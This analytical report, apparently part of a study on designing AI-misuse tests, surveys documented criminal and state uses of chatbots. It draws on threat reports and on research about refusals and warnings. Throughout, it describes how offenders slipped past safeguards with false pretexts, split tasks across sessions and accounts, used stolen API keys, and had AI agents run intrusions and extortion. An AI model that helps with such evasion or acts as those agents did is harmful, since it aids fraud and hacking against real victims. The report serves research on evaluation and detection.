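Fraudsters mostly ask AI systems for ordinary work, above all translation. The best public evidence comes from threat reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the cases involve scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar, where criminal groups hire or force people to chat with victims online. As in Boko Haram's AI units, the person typing often does one job in a much larger operation.

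### Translating a scam

The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. It offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some online sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand. The network then asked people for a deposit or a fee to unlock larger rewards. OpenAI calls it "Wrong Number" because it happened to text an OpenAI investigator.

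Most of the network's requests were for translation. An operator would paste in an incoming message to read it in Chinese, then have a Chinese reply translated into the other person's language, which might be English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole. The cold messages that started the scam were a small part of the work. The routine greetings that followed on WhatsApp don't seem to have come from ChatGPT, probably because the scammers could send everyone the same text.

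A translator doesn't need to know what a conversation is for, so the operators had no reason to explain it.

A second network, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls it "False Witness" and reports that its most common request was again to translate messages to and from victims. Some users asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. An immigrant writing to a landlord might ask for the same things.

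Other requests from False Witness were easier to recognise as fraud. The scammers had ChatGPT produce fake attorney registration records and fake bar association membership cards. A benchmark writer would probably include the membership card, because its purpose is clear, and leave out the translations that the scammers needed every day.

### Invented people

Scammers also ask AI systems to create fake personas. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an investment scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake experts and employees. They then asked for social media messages in those characters' voices. Often they pasted in what seemed to be a target's message and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as the character. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, these pasted messages suggest that the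 scheme was having some success.

Another Cambodian operation invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were already chatting about investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence. The scammers had written every part in Chinese and asked ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation at once, as a playwright might with a scene.

Some of the invented talk had nothing to do with money. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that a romance and investment scam used to translate and write short comments, mainly in Japanese, Chinese and English. The scammers often pursued American men in their forties who worked in medicine. They approached these men by replying to their social media posts about golf with friendly remarks that no grader would object to.

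### A fake dating agency

OpenAI's "Date Bait" case covers a romance scam from its first advertisement to its bookkeeping. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, used several ChatGPT accounts and one OpenAI API account. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and aimed the advertisements at Indonesian men interested in luxury. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram.

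On Telegram, the scammers used both automated messages and human operators who used ChatGPT. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card or pay a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final and largest demand the "kill". After he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and closed the case.

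The scammers also asked for help with ordinary business tasks: updating a website, connecting it to OpenAI's programming interface and analysing their finances. ChatGPT translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, who worked in departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". It also wrote daily reports that looked much like sales forecasts, apart from the word "kill". They listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end.

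One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. The word is one of the clearest triggering cues in any of the threat reports, but tax advice doesn't help anyone defraud a victim. A model that refused any request containing the word would refuse this one but still translate the mentor's messages.

### Debts, dormitories and other office work

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time, and also impersonated police officers to demand fines. The network used its accounts to make images of forged passports and legal notices, keep records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and translate discussions about visas and work permits.

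Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI can't tell what happened to any one person, but its findings match public reporting on gangs that lure workers with job offers and then trap them through debt. Some of the people who typed these requests may therefore have been victims. A record of staff debts, an ordinary payroll document in most companies, may have been part of forced labour in Poipet, and a grader checking only for fraud would miss it.

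A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its operators asked what penalties people face if caught running online scams. A manager might ask this to weigh the risk, and a trafficked worker might ask it out of fear of going to the police.

People running a covert influence campaign also used ChatGPT for office work, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). They had it extract usernames, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports.

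Leaked files from scam centres support the companies' accounts of large-scale translation. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) includes an Associated Press interview with Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a centre in Myanmar. He had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people from at least 17 countries in one month.

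The Associated Press and the television programme Frontline found that developers had used American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini, to build software for such centres. The software helps scammers work in dozens of languages and lets their bosses monitor them. If it adds its own instructions to each message, workers like Koorimannil don't write the requests to the model themselves, and thousands of prompts would share the wording of one developer who may never have spoken to a victim.

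### Malware, one repair at a time

Programmers who write malware can ask about one broken piece of code without mentioning the rest. In a case that OpenAI calls "ScopeCreep", a Russian-speaking hacker hid malware in a copy of a popular gaming tool. The hacker used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned the account and opened another. In one conversation, the hacker asked about a web request that didn't work, and in others, about sending notifications through Telegram. When the program crashed, the hacker pasted in the error message and the code.

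Most of these conversations would have looked like a programmer asking for help with a bug. A request to change the settings of Windows' antivirus program was more suspicious, but system administrators sometimes need to do that too. The hacker split the session across many accounts. OpenAI still found the accounts through its large-scale detection process, and the error messages the hacker pasted gave its investigators a view of the hacker's live servers.

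Another Russian-speaking operator used a few accounts and worked on the same code across conversations. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator mostly asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code", pieces that also have legitimate uses. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows. Others were for simple tasks, such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups partly because the operator had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

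In a cluster of Korean-language accounts, each account seems to have been used for one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network. One request was for a sample privacy policy for an app store. Someone who read only the history of the account that made this request might think the user was a developer preparing to publish an app. The cluster was also used to draft phishing emails, which made its purpose much clearer once investigators had linked the accounts.

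### How much one request can reveal

OpenAI says much of the misuse it finds is in a "gray zone" of requests that "could, depending on their context, indicate either innocuous activities or abuse". The table lists the main types from the cases above.

| Request | Who made it | Who else might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a chat in both directions | Wrong Number, Date Bait, False Witness | A shop with foreign customers |
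| Answer a message in someone else's voice | Cambodian investment scam | An assistant who handles a manager's mail |
| Write a biography of an invented person | Cambodian investment scam | A novelist |
| Fix a piece of code | ScopeCreep | Any programmer |
| Write a daily report or a staff schedule | Date Bait, the Myanmar centre | Any manager |
| Make an image of an official document | Poipet, False Witness | A prop maker, but few others |

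Only the last type of request would be suspicious coming from most people. Fraudsters can get some kinds of help without breaking a platform's rules. A scam operation very likely based in Nigeria pointed ChatGPT to a social media platform's terms of service and asked it to check whether proposed advertisements complied. Honest advertisers presumably ask for the same check.

OpenAI banned accounts that resembled North Korean schemes in which people get remote technology jobs under false identities. The users asked for résumés tailored to particular job descriptions, and for answers to application questions and coding assignments. Many honest applicants ask for the same things, so a request for one person's résumé is normal, but a script that keeps producing consistent but fictitious careers is strong evidence of fraud.

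A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much a pattern can add. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scam centre. Compared with other users, the people using these accounts are 10 times as likely to translate chats in both directions, 20 times as likely to write about deposits that unlock bonuses, 10 times as likely to invent several personal profiles, and 50 times as likely to keep a list of people with a sum to collect from each.

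The list alone raises the probability that an account belongs to a scam centre from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Together, the four habits multiply the odds by 10 × 20 × 10 × 50, or 100,000, which raises the probability to about 91%. That figure is too high, because the calculation treats the habits as independent. A real dating agency with foreign customers might have two or three of them for the same innocent reason. An investigator would therefore need more evidence to be 91% sure, but would still learn far more from the account than from any one request.

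Single requests are even harder to judge because the targets of scams also use AI systems. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. The same request, such as a pasted message about a deposit and a bonus, may come from a scammer checking a translation or from a target who wants to know what the message says and whether to believe it.

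Choosing better examples can't fix this problem in a test of single requests. If the tester includes the translation request and counts an answer as harmful, the model gets a better score for refusing to help victims. Leaving it out omits the most common request in several of these cases. A model could then have a compliance rate of 0% because it refused every request for a forged membership card, even if it would translate for a scam centre.

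Longer tests would help with some of these cases. In Date Bait, a tester could give the model a series of requests from one account and check whether it detected signs of fraud by the time it wrote the daily report. In ScopeCreep, even a complete conversation wouldn't be enough, because the model received one repair request at a time and only OpenAI could compare the accounts. A test there would have to examine the company's monitoring instead of the model. In Poipet, even OpenAI began investigating only after WhatsApp gave it a lead.

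### Broad instructions to steal data

Some hackers now ask AI systems to do a whole job rather than a small piece of it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* reports that one or more attackers targeted 17 organisations in health care, government and religion within a month in 2025. They used Claude to get into networks, analyse the stolen data and write extortion demands meant to pressure victims psychologically. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

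Anthropic published the case in an August 2025 report that also covered a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that sold made-up identities. According to Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, these fraudsters had Claude check card details automatically, write emotionally intelligent messages and build profiles of victims from stolen data. A request to write such messages could seem innocent, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to check stolen cards in bulk.

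By 2026 some requests had become very broad. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes several hackers it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. The hackers gave Claude general goals, such as using a stolen password or retrieving data from many targets. Claude then examined the system, wrote and ran programs, and repeated these steps until it had finished. The hackers may very often not have understood the systems they were breaking into.

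In one attack, a single stolen access token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data on about 200 customers of a software company. Graders of a misuse test based on these attacks would have to read the commands an agent runs, because they can't tell from a short instruction like "see what this key opens" whose key it is. A company's own security staff might give the same instruction about a key they found in their code.

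One attacker also claimed to have earned genuine rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies involved in the extortion. If so, the attacker could truthfully say they hunted bugs for a living while extorting a company that had paid them to do it.

Some misuse by hackers is less advanced. Anthropic used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, Anthropic recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account, and 67.3% of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. The catalogue covers what attackers do, not how they word requests, so these figures can help a tester choose tasks but not phrasing.

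### Did the AI give them anything new?

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much AI adds to hackers' abilities. In its 2025 reports on hackers, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had provided new offensive capabilities. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that individuals working alone had run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

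Part of the disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI looked for capabilities that the attackers couldn't have got from public sources, whereas Anthropic asks whether AI increased an attack's speed, scale or depth. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to write to victims in six languages has gained no new capability by OpenAI's standard, since translators already existed, but could have gained a lot by Anthropic's.

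OpenAI's cases mostly involved people who asked a chatbot for text or code in 2025, while many of Anthropic's involved agents that carried out attacks in 2026. Improvements in the models could explain some of the gap. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, which would show more uplift than average even if the models hadn't improved.

Attackers who get ordinary help from an AI system can still make basic mistakes. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone of phishing emails, swap words for regional equivalents and add references to particular institutions, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also discussed fine details of encryption with ChatGPT, then used a simple fixed key. A grader who read only ChatGPT's answers would overestimate how good the finished attack was.

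### Several models for one job

No single AI company sees everything fraudsters and hackers ask. The Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and fix code, and researched what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't establish whether they went ahead with the automation or which model they chose.

Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that divided the work among different AI models and people. Claude chatted with users as thousands of invented people, following a fixed sequence of stages. Other companies' models handled images and suggested quick replies, and real people appeared on live video when a user asked. The system also invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The company whose model handled the images might have seen only photographs, with no sign of what the conversations were about.

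A low compliance rate on one model doesn't mean much by itself when offenders can use several, as with Boko Haram's choice of six chatbots. The operators here could also split the job, giving sensitive steps to a less strict model and using the one that writes best for the conversation. To measure the uplift from one model, a tester would have to estimate how much worse the operation would run without it if the others were still available.

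Misuse is harder to detect when it comes through a stolen account. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took a victim's access key for an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacker who targeted European political parties rotated between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. Such an account's history mixes the owner's requests with the hacker's, so a monitor that judged it as a whole might see mostly ordinary business use.

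### Which cases get into the reports

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found, so readers can't use them to estimate how many hackers run fleets of agents. The report would be very unlikely to include a fraudster who only had Claude translate twenty messages.

The study of 832 accounts is larger but has a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company chose these accounts from those it banned in that period because it knew enough about their activities to classify the techniques. This probably favored people who asked for more, or asked more openly, because they left more to classify.

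OpenAI publishes a wider range of cases, including dull ones, but it found some of them by chance. In two of its scam investigations, scammers had texted an OpenAI investigator. Scammers who text random phone numbers are more likely to reach an investigator than those who approach people individually about golf.

Neither company quotes many prompts in full, so a tester can't tell whether scammers who want a translation write "translate this", paste the message without any instruction or explain who will read it. Readers can nearly reconstruct the request only in rare cases, such as when a Cambodian network told ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its output so that the network's messages would look less like AI writing.

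The evidence on results is weaker still. OpenAI estimated that Date Bait's operators may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it relied mainly on what the scammers typed. Staff who report to a supervisor may exaggerate their takings, and OpenAI couldn't check the figures.

OpenAI also has an interest in saying that its models refused clearly malicious requests and provided nothing new. Outsiders can't verify either statement without the prompts. The finding that many requests were ordinary is more credible, because it doesn't flatter the company to have ChatGPT do a lot of useful work for criminals without refusing. Accounts that send only ordinary requests are the hardest to detect, so they are probably more common among fraudsters than the published cases suggest.

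## Do offenders state their purpose, hide it or leave it out?

Someone who wants help with a crime can state the purpose, give a false one or leave it out. Many of the scammers who used ChatGPT as a translator apparently left it out.

### Requests with no purpose

Bare requests are easy to overlook because they are hard to recognise as harmful. An expert asked to write ten requests that a criminal might send will want colleagues to see at once what is wrong with each, and a few lines of broken code wouldn't show them. Similarly, a former fighter telling a researcher how he used chatbots is more likely to remember and mention a question about bombs than his fortieth question about an engine.

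In fraud and hacking, requests that state no purpose are probably the most common kind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers mostly use language models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. Few users give a reason when they ask for help fixing a program. The report covers attackers' tasks, not how they introduce them, so this is an inference, but OpenAI's scam cases also support it.

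Some people leave out their purpose because they don't think to mention it, and others do so to hide it. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session showed the whole project. An Iranian spyware developer broke his projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards handled the pieces less consistently.

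The network of fake dating apps left its purpose out entirely. Its developers gave Claude standing instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single chat revealed how the apps made money from the people they deceived. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the apps in two weeks.

A request can look suspicious even if it states no purpose. Google saw an attacker ask a model, without giving a reason, to identify the exact computer that a prominent person used and to find photographs of that person using it. It is hard to think of many legitimate reasons to ask for this.

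### The pretexts of state-linked hackers

The best-documented pretexts come from hackers who work, or appear to work, for governments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. He then claimed to be playing in a "capture-the-flag" contest, in which people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, and Gemini helped him.

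According to Google, he kept using the contest as his excuse for several weeks, including when he asked about phishing and about software that would give him remote control of web servers. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

An Iranian state group known as TEMP.Zagros or MuddyWater told Gemini that its members were students or were writing papers on cybersecurity. But they then pasted in a script containing the address of their own control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

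Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software then divided each attack into many small technical tasks and gave them to other copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself and didn't reveal the attack it was part of.

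Offenders used similar cover stories in 2026. A group that Google calls UNC2814 posed as a researcher auditing routers for security flaws, and told Gemini to act as an expert in the field. A Chinese user working on a system to intercept torpedoes presented himself to Claude as a manufacturer in the American defence industry. His story fitted badly with his requests, since he wanted the specification in Chinese for a Chinese defence company. In Malaysia, the operators of a platform for manipulating elections presented it as a defence against disinformation, but in their own documents they advertised it as a "real-time political operations ecosystem".

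Most of these people claimed a job or hobby in which their question would be normal, so they had to know what a security auditor or a contestant asks about. The Boko Haram member who recalled how others got past restrictions gave the example of a film, a pretext anyone could think of. Even a false pretext may therefore reveal something about the asker's background.

Testers also need to separate the role a user claims from the role a user gives the model. A Chinese contractor told Claude to play a senior analyst serving the Chinese government, then had it write briefings on dissidents, apparently for that government. The role-play reflected the contractor's real purpose. Counting all role-play as pretext would group this contractor with the fake contestant.

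### Telling the model the truth

Other offenders besides the contractor were also open with Claude. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to get around Anthropic's block on their country, but then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs, and described their work as part of a "soft war". A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news stories called his program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

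Propagandists often have to explain their purpose to get what they want, whereas scammers can get a message translated and hackers can get code debugged without doing so. An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used a file to give Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions, which was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. He also had Claude write speeches for two people to give at the United Nations as independent witnesses. He had to tell Claude what to leave out, so he specified that neither speech should mention the UAE.

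Some of these users probably didn't think of themselves as offenders. Staff at a local Chinese state security office used Claude for daily reports on overseas dissidents as part of their office work, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. Many people who asked forums how to spy on their partners also seem to have felt justified, and they were just as open about their purpose.

A buyer at a Moscow design bureau hid his purpose from suppliers but stated it to his director, and he used Claude to write to both. The emails to suppliers disguised who would receive the goods, while the briefings for his director said plainly that the aim was to get around European trade controls. Someone who read only the emails would learn little about how open he was with Claude.

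### Do offenders avoid overt language?

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that standard benchmarks contain far too many triggering cues. As part of this argument, they claim that even minimally skilled offenders rarely use "overt, self-incriminating language". If that is true, such language should appear in only a small part of any realistic test.

They cite nothing for that sentence. They argue that such language easily triggers safety mechanisms, which explains why a well-informed offender would avoid it but doesn't show that most offenders are well informed. Elsewhere they cite ten works to support three properties of real attacks. To support the property that attackers conceal their intent, they cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on hiding malicious code in a compiler, a 2002 book by Kevin Mitnick and William Simon on tricking people into giving up secrets, and a 2022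 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which recruited workers attacked a language model. Many of the other works deal with spam filters, altered images or the detection of unusual data. None of the ten measures how real offenders write to chatbots.

The argument is also partly circular. If a real attack is defined as one that conceals its intent, a 13-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to kill a friend hasn't made one, however serious he is. That definition is reasonable for research on people who try to defeat safeguards, but it can't settle how many people with harmful aims try to defeat them.

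The cases so far are mixed. That teenager and the Missouri student who damaged cars were open about their purpose, while Livelsberger and Ikner gave no reported purpose. The Acton suspect's fiction may or may not have been a pretext. Former Boko Haram members described both blunt questions and false stories. State-linked hackers often claimed a false role, but state propagandists often told the truth.

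A few blunt offenders don't refute Golchin and Wetter's claim that bluntness is rare. They may also be overrepresented, since people who ask openly are easier to catch. The propaganda and surveillance cases are stronger evidence against the claim, because these users had government backing, worked for weeks or months, and still described their aims in detail. The evidence doesn't support applying the claim to all offenders.

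It may still be right about most harmful requests, but for a different reason. If bare requests are the most common kind, overt language is rare mainly because most offenders have no need to mention the crime, rather than because they disguise it skilfully. This affects what testers should put in place of the triggering cues. Testers who believe offenders are cunning would write elaborate cover stories, which could be as unlike a scammer's translation request as the phrases they replaced.

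The claim is also easier to defend if it covers only vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter's example of overt language is a request that names the crime of identity theft. But people can be open about their aims without using the legal name of an offence. The Iranian officials wrote about doctrine and duty, and the Chinese security offices wrote about "stability maintenance".

### Skill, planning, fear and trust

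Offenders' skill only partly explains whether they state their purpose. Anthropic writes in its section on biology that users who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated, because sophisticated users can make their work look beneficial. This is plausible for biology, where vaccine and weapons projects can require the same analysis, but it fits propaganda poorly, as the UAE case shows.

Malware that sends requests to an AI model is a useful comparison because a programmer wrote each request in advance. Three such programs handle the purpose differently. One, which Google describes as used by the Russian state group APT28 against Ukraine, requests commands for copying a victim's documents and gives no reason. An experimental program called PROMPTFLUX openly requests code that will evade antivirus software. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, gives the model a harmless role to play.

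How much offenders planned doesn't explain which of them hid their purpose either. The Yemeni missile builders and the UAE's operator both ran long projects, but only the missile builders hid what they were doing from Claude. Livelsberger asked his questions five days before the explosion and the Missouri student asked for advice minutes after his crime, yet neither is known to have used a pretext.

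Some of these people clearly feared detection, but often by someone other than the AI company. Livelsberger was thinking about being traced when he asked ChatGPT how to buy a phone without identifying himself, yet the service could keep a record of his question. The Iranian propagandists disguised their location and then told Claude where they worked. They seem to have expected to be checked at sign-up but thought the conversation was private.

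Trust in the chatbot would explain that and the Missouri student's confession, but not the hacker's behavior in the capture-the-flag case. He trusted Gemini enough to ask it openly about a compromised system, and changed his story only when it declined. His skill, plans and reasons to fear detection were presumably the same a few minutes later, but he had learned what Gemini wouldn't answer.

This is one case, but it is the only one that compares a person with himself. Users probably give pretexts because they expect a refusal, either from experience or because someone has taught them to. Boko Haram's members could learn this from trainers, and some came to see the restrictions as "manageable rather than prohibitive", according to ADF Magazine. People who don't expect a refusal tend to leave the purpose out unless the task requires it.

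If this is right, the share of open requests depends on the model as well as on the offenders. People have no reason to invent a story for a chatbot that answers blunt questions. Proportions from 2024 chatbots could therefore be wrong for a stricter model in 2026, even if the same people used both.

### Can anyone estimate the proportions?

The proportions can change completely depending on whether we count requests or people. Suppose a fraudster sends 200 translation requests without stating a purpose, a hacker sends one request with a pretext and then 49 without stating a purpose, and a lone attacker sends one request that openly states its purpose. Of the 251 requests, 249 (99%) state no purpose. If we count people instead and classify the hacker as using a pretext, each approach accounts for a third.

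Automation widens this gap because one person may state a purpose once, truly or falsely, while agents generate thousands of requests that never repeat it. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that hackers are moving from basic prompts to agents that work more independently.

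There are too few cases of lone attackers to estimate how often they state, hide or leave out their purpose. Some information about the stated purpose is public for only four of the seven cases set out earlier, and one of those four involved fiction. Even if the four were a random sample and the fiction was a pretext, the 95% confidence interval for the share of lone attackers who use a pretext would run from about 0.6% to 81%.

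The largest set of banned hackers doesn't show whether they stated their purpose. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study for risk, based partly on how clear the user's intent was. But intent can be clear without a stated purpose, as when someone asks for ransomware and gives no explanation. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Because the rest also covered the harm done and the help the model could give, this doesn't show whether skilled hackers are more secretive.

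For most groups, the evidence supports a rough ranking at best.

| Group | Purpose they tend to give | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | None | Companies describe the tasks but quote few prompts |
| Hackers | None for routine work, often a security role for attacks | Companies report the cases they noticed |
| State propaganda and surveillance offices | Often the true one | A small number of cases, chosen as notable |
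| Armed groups | All three kinds occur | Memories of 27 people from one movement |
| Lone attackers | Unknown | Few public logs |

The ranking is most certain for fraudsters, because much of what several networks asked for was translation and office work. Even for them, nobody outside the AI companies can say whether requests that give no purpose are 60% of the total or 95%. A company could find out by randomly sampling sessions from the accounts it has banned and recording what purpose, if any, each user gave. The sample would still exclude offenders the company had not caught.

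## What do offenders do after a refusal?

After a chatbot refuses a request, the person can give up, reword the request, split it into pieces, wait, or switch to another account or model. They can also take the question to a search engine, a manual or another person. Single-prompt tests stop at the first refusal, and tests with a persistent expert continue past it, so neither kind measures how many people would give up. The best evidence on that comes from warnings shown to people who look for child sexual abuse material, not from chatbots.

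### Warnings on a fake website

Researchers can't lawfully offer abuse material, so Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, substituted "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger. They ran a fitness website aimed at young Australian men and placed an advertisement on it for a pornography site that didn't exist. Of the 419 people who clicked the advertisement, 100 went straight to the entrance page. The rest first saw one of four warnings, about harm to viewers, harm to the performers, the police's ability to trace internet addresses, or possible illegality. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, the researchers counted a click on "enter" as an attempt to get in and showed the person a notice about routine maintenance.

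Without a warning, 27% of people turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one. The message about illegality worked best. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the design with a fake site that promised free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) returned to "barely legal" pornography and added warnings with a therapeutic theme.

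| Fake site | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, first trial | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Swapping sexual images | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| "Barely legal" pornography, later trial | 474 | About 75% | 35–47% |

The warnings were shown to people at random, so they very probably caused most of these differences. But in the most successful group of the first trial, where 52% turned back, about 27% of the group would probably have done so without a warning. Testers estimating how many people keep trying after a refusal need the 52% figure. The 25-point difference is more useful for deciding whether to put up a warning.

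The participants had clicked an advertisement on a fitness website, and someone who has planned a crime would probably be harder to deter. On the other hand, participants could continue past the warnings with one click, whereas a chatbot user who is refused has to find another way to ask. The trials also recorded only one decision per person, so they can't show whether the men who turned back visited a real pornography site that evening.

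### Warnings on real searches

In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) examined Pornhub in the United Kingdom, which displayed a warning when someone used a search term associated with abuse material. From March 2022, a simple chatbot called reThink appeared with the warning and told users about a confidential counselling service. Over about the next year, 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of those triggered only one.

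That figure probably overstates how many people gave up. The study counted all activity under one browser's tracking cookie as one session, so a man who searched again in a private window could count as two people who had each stopped. Some search terms were ambiguous, and some users may never have wanted abuse material. Scanlan and colleagues also had no data from before the warnings began, so they couldn't tell how many people would have searched only once without a warning.

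The paper reports a small group of users whom the warnings didn't seem to affect. It gives the group's size as 5,637 sessions in one place and 0.15% of warned sessions in another, but 5,637 would be about 0.26%. The larger group that saw more than one warning matters more to a tester. It made up about 18% of warned sessions but received roughly 36% of the warnings, so a tester who drew searches at random from these logs would pick up too many from persistent users.

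Most people who came to Pornhub looking for abuse material stayed after the warning and watched legal videos. Scanlan and colleagues couldn't see whether they later tried other websites.

In February 2025, Google replaced a notice about reporting child sexual abuse material with one about its consequences and where to get anonymous help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would have been under the old notice. The study compared two warnings, so the effect of showing a warning rather than none could be much larger.

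Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who closes Google and opens Tor leaves the same log as someone who stops. The study also counted people who searched once and then no more as having given up, which could include people who were only curious. For example, after police arrested a former Danish politician over abuse material, many people in Denmark probably searched once to read about the case.

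Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, doesn't only warn users but blocks any search that contains one of 1,281 terms and offers a link to a self-help programme. Of these cases, it is the closest to a chatbot's refusal. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, counted 3.1 million blocked searches in 140 days, about 16% of all searches on the site. When Ahmia redesigned its message halfway through, the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. The share of searches blocked didn't detectably change, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest fall. Ahmia doesn't track individual users, so nobody knows how many tried again after a block.

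People's own accounts differ depending on who is asked. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes a survey of over 6,000 people who had searched for abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour, but that figure includes anyone who paused briefly and carried on. In the interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, the few participants who remembered an online warning had closed or ignored it. All of them had gone on to offend, so the study couldn't include anyone whom a warning had stopped for good.

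### What chatbot users typed next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two large public chat collections. The main analysis includes 22,242 conversations in which a moderation tool rated the user's first message at least slightly risky and the chatbot refused it. The user sent another message in only 3,046 of them, about 14%. Kireyev used an AI model to sort these follow-ups by type. The table converts the results into shares of all 22,242 refusals.

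| Next step in the same conversation | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86.3% |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 7.0% |
| Escalated, for example with role-play, manipulation or threats | 2.3% |
| Sent an empty message, which made the chatbot reply again | 1.8% |
| Changed the subject | 1.2% |
| Complained | 1.0% |
| Thanked the chatbot or sent something else | 0.5% |

About 11% of refusals led to another try in the same conversation. Repeating or rewording the request was three times as common as escalating, so a tester who simulates persistence only with elaborate tricks would leave out the more common behavior.

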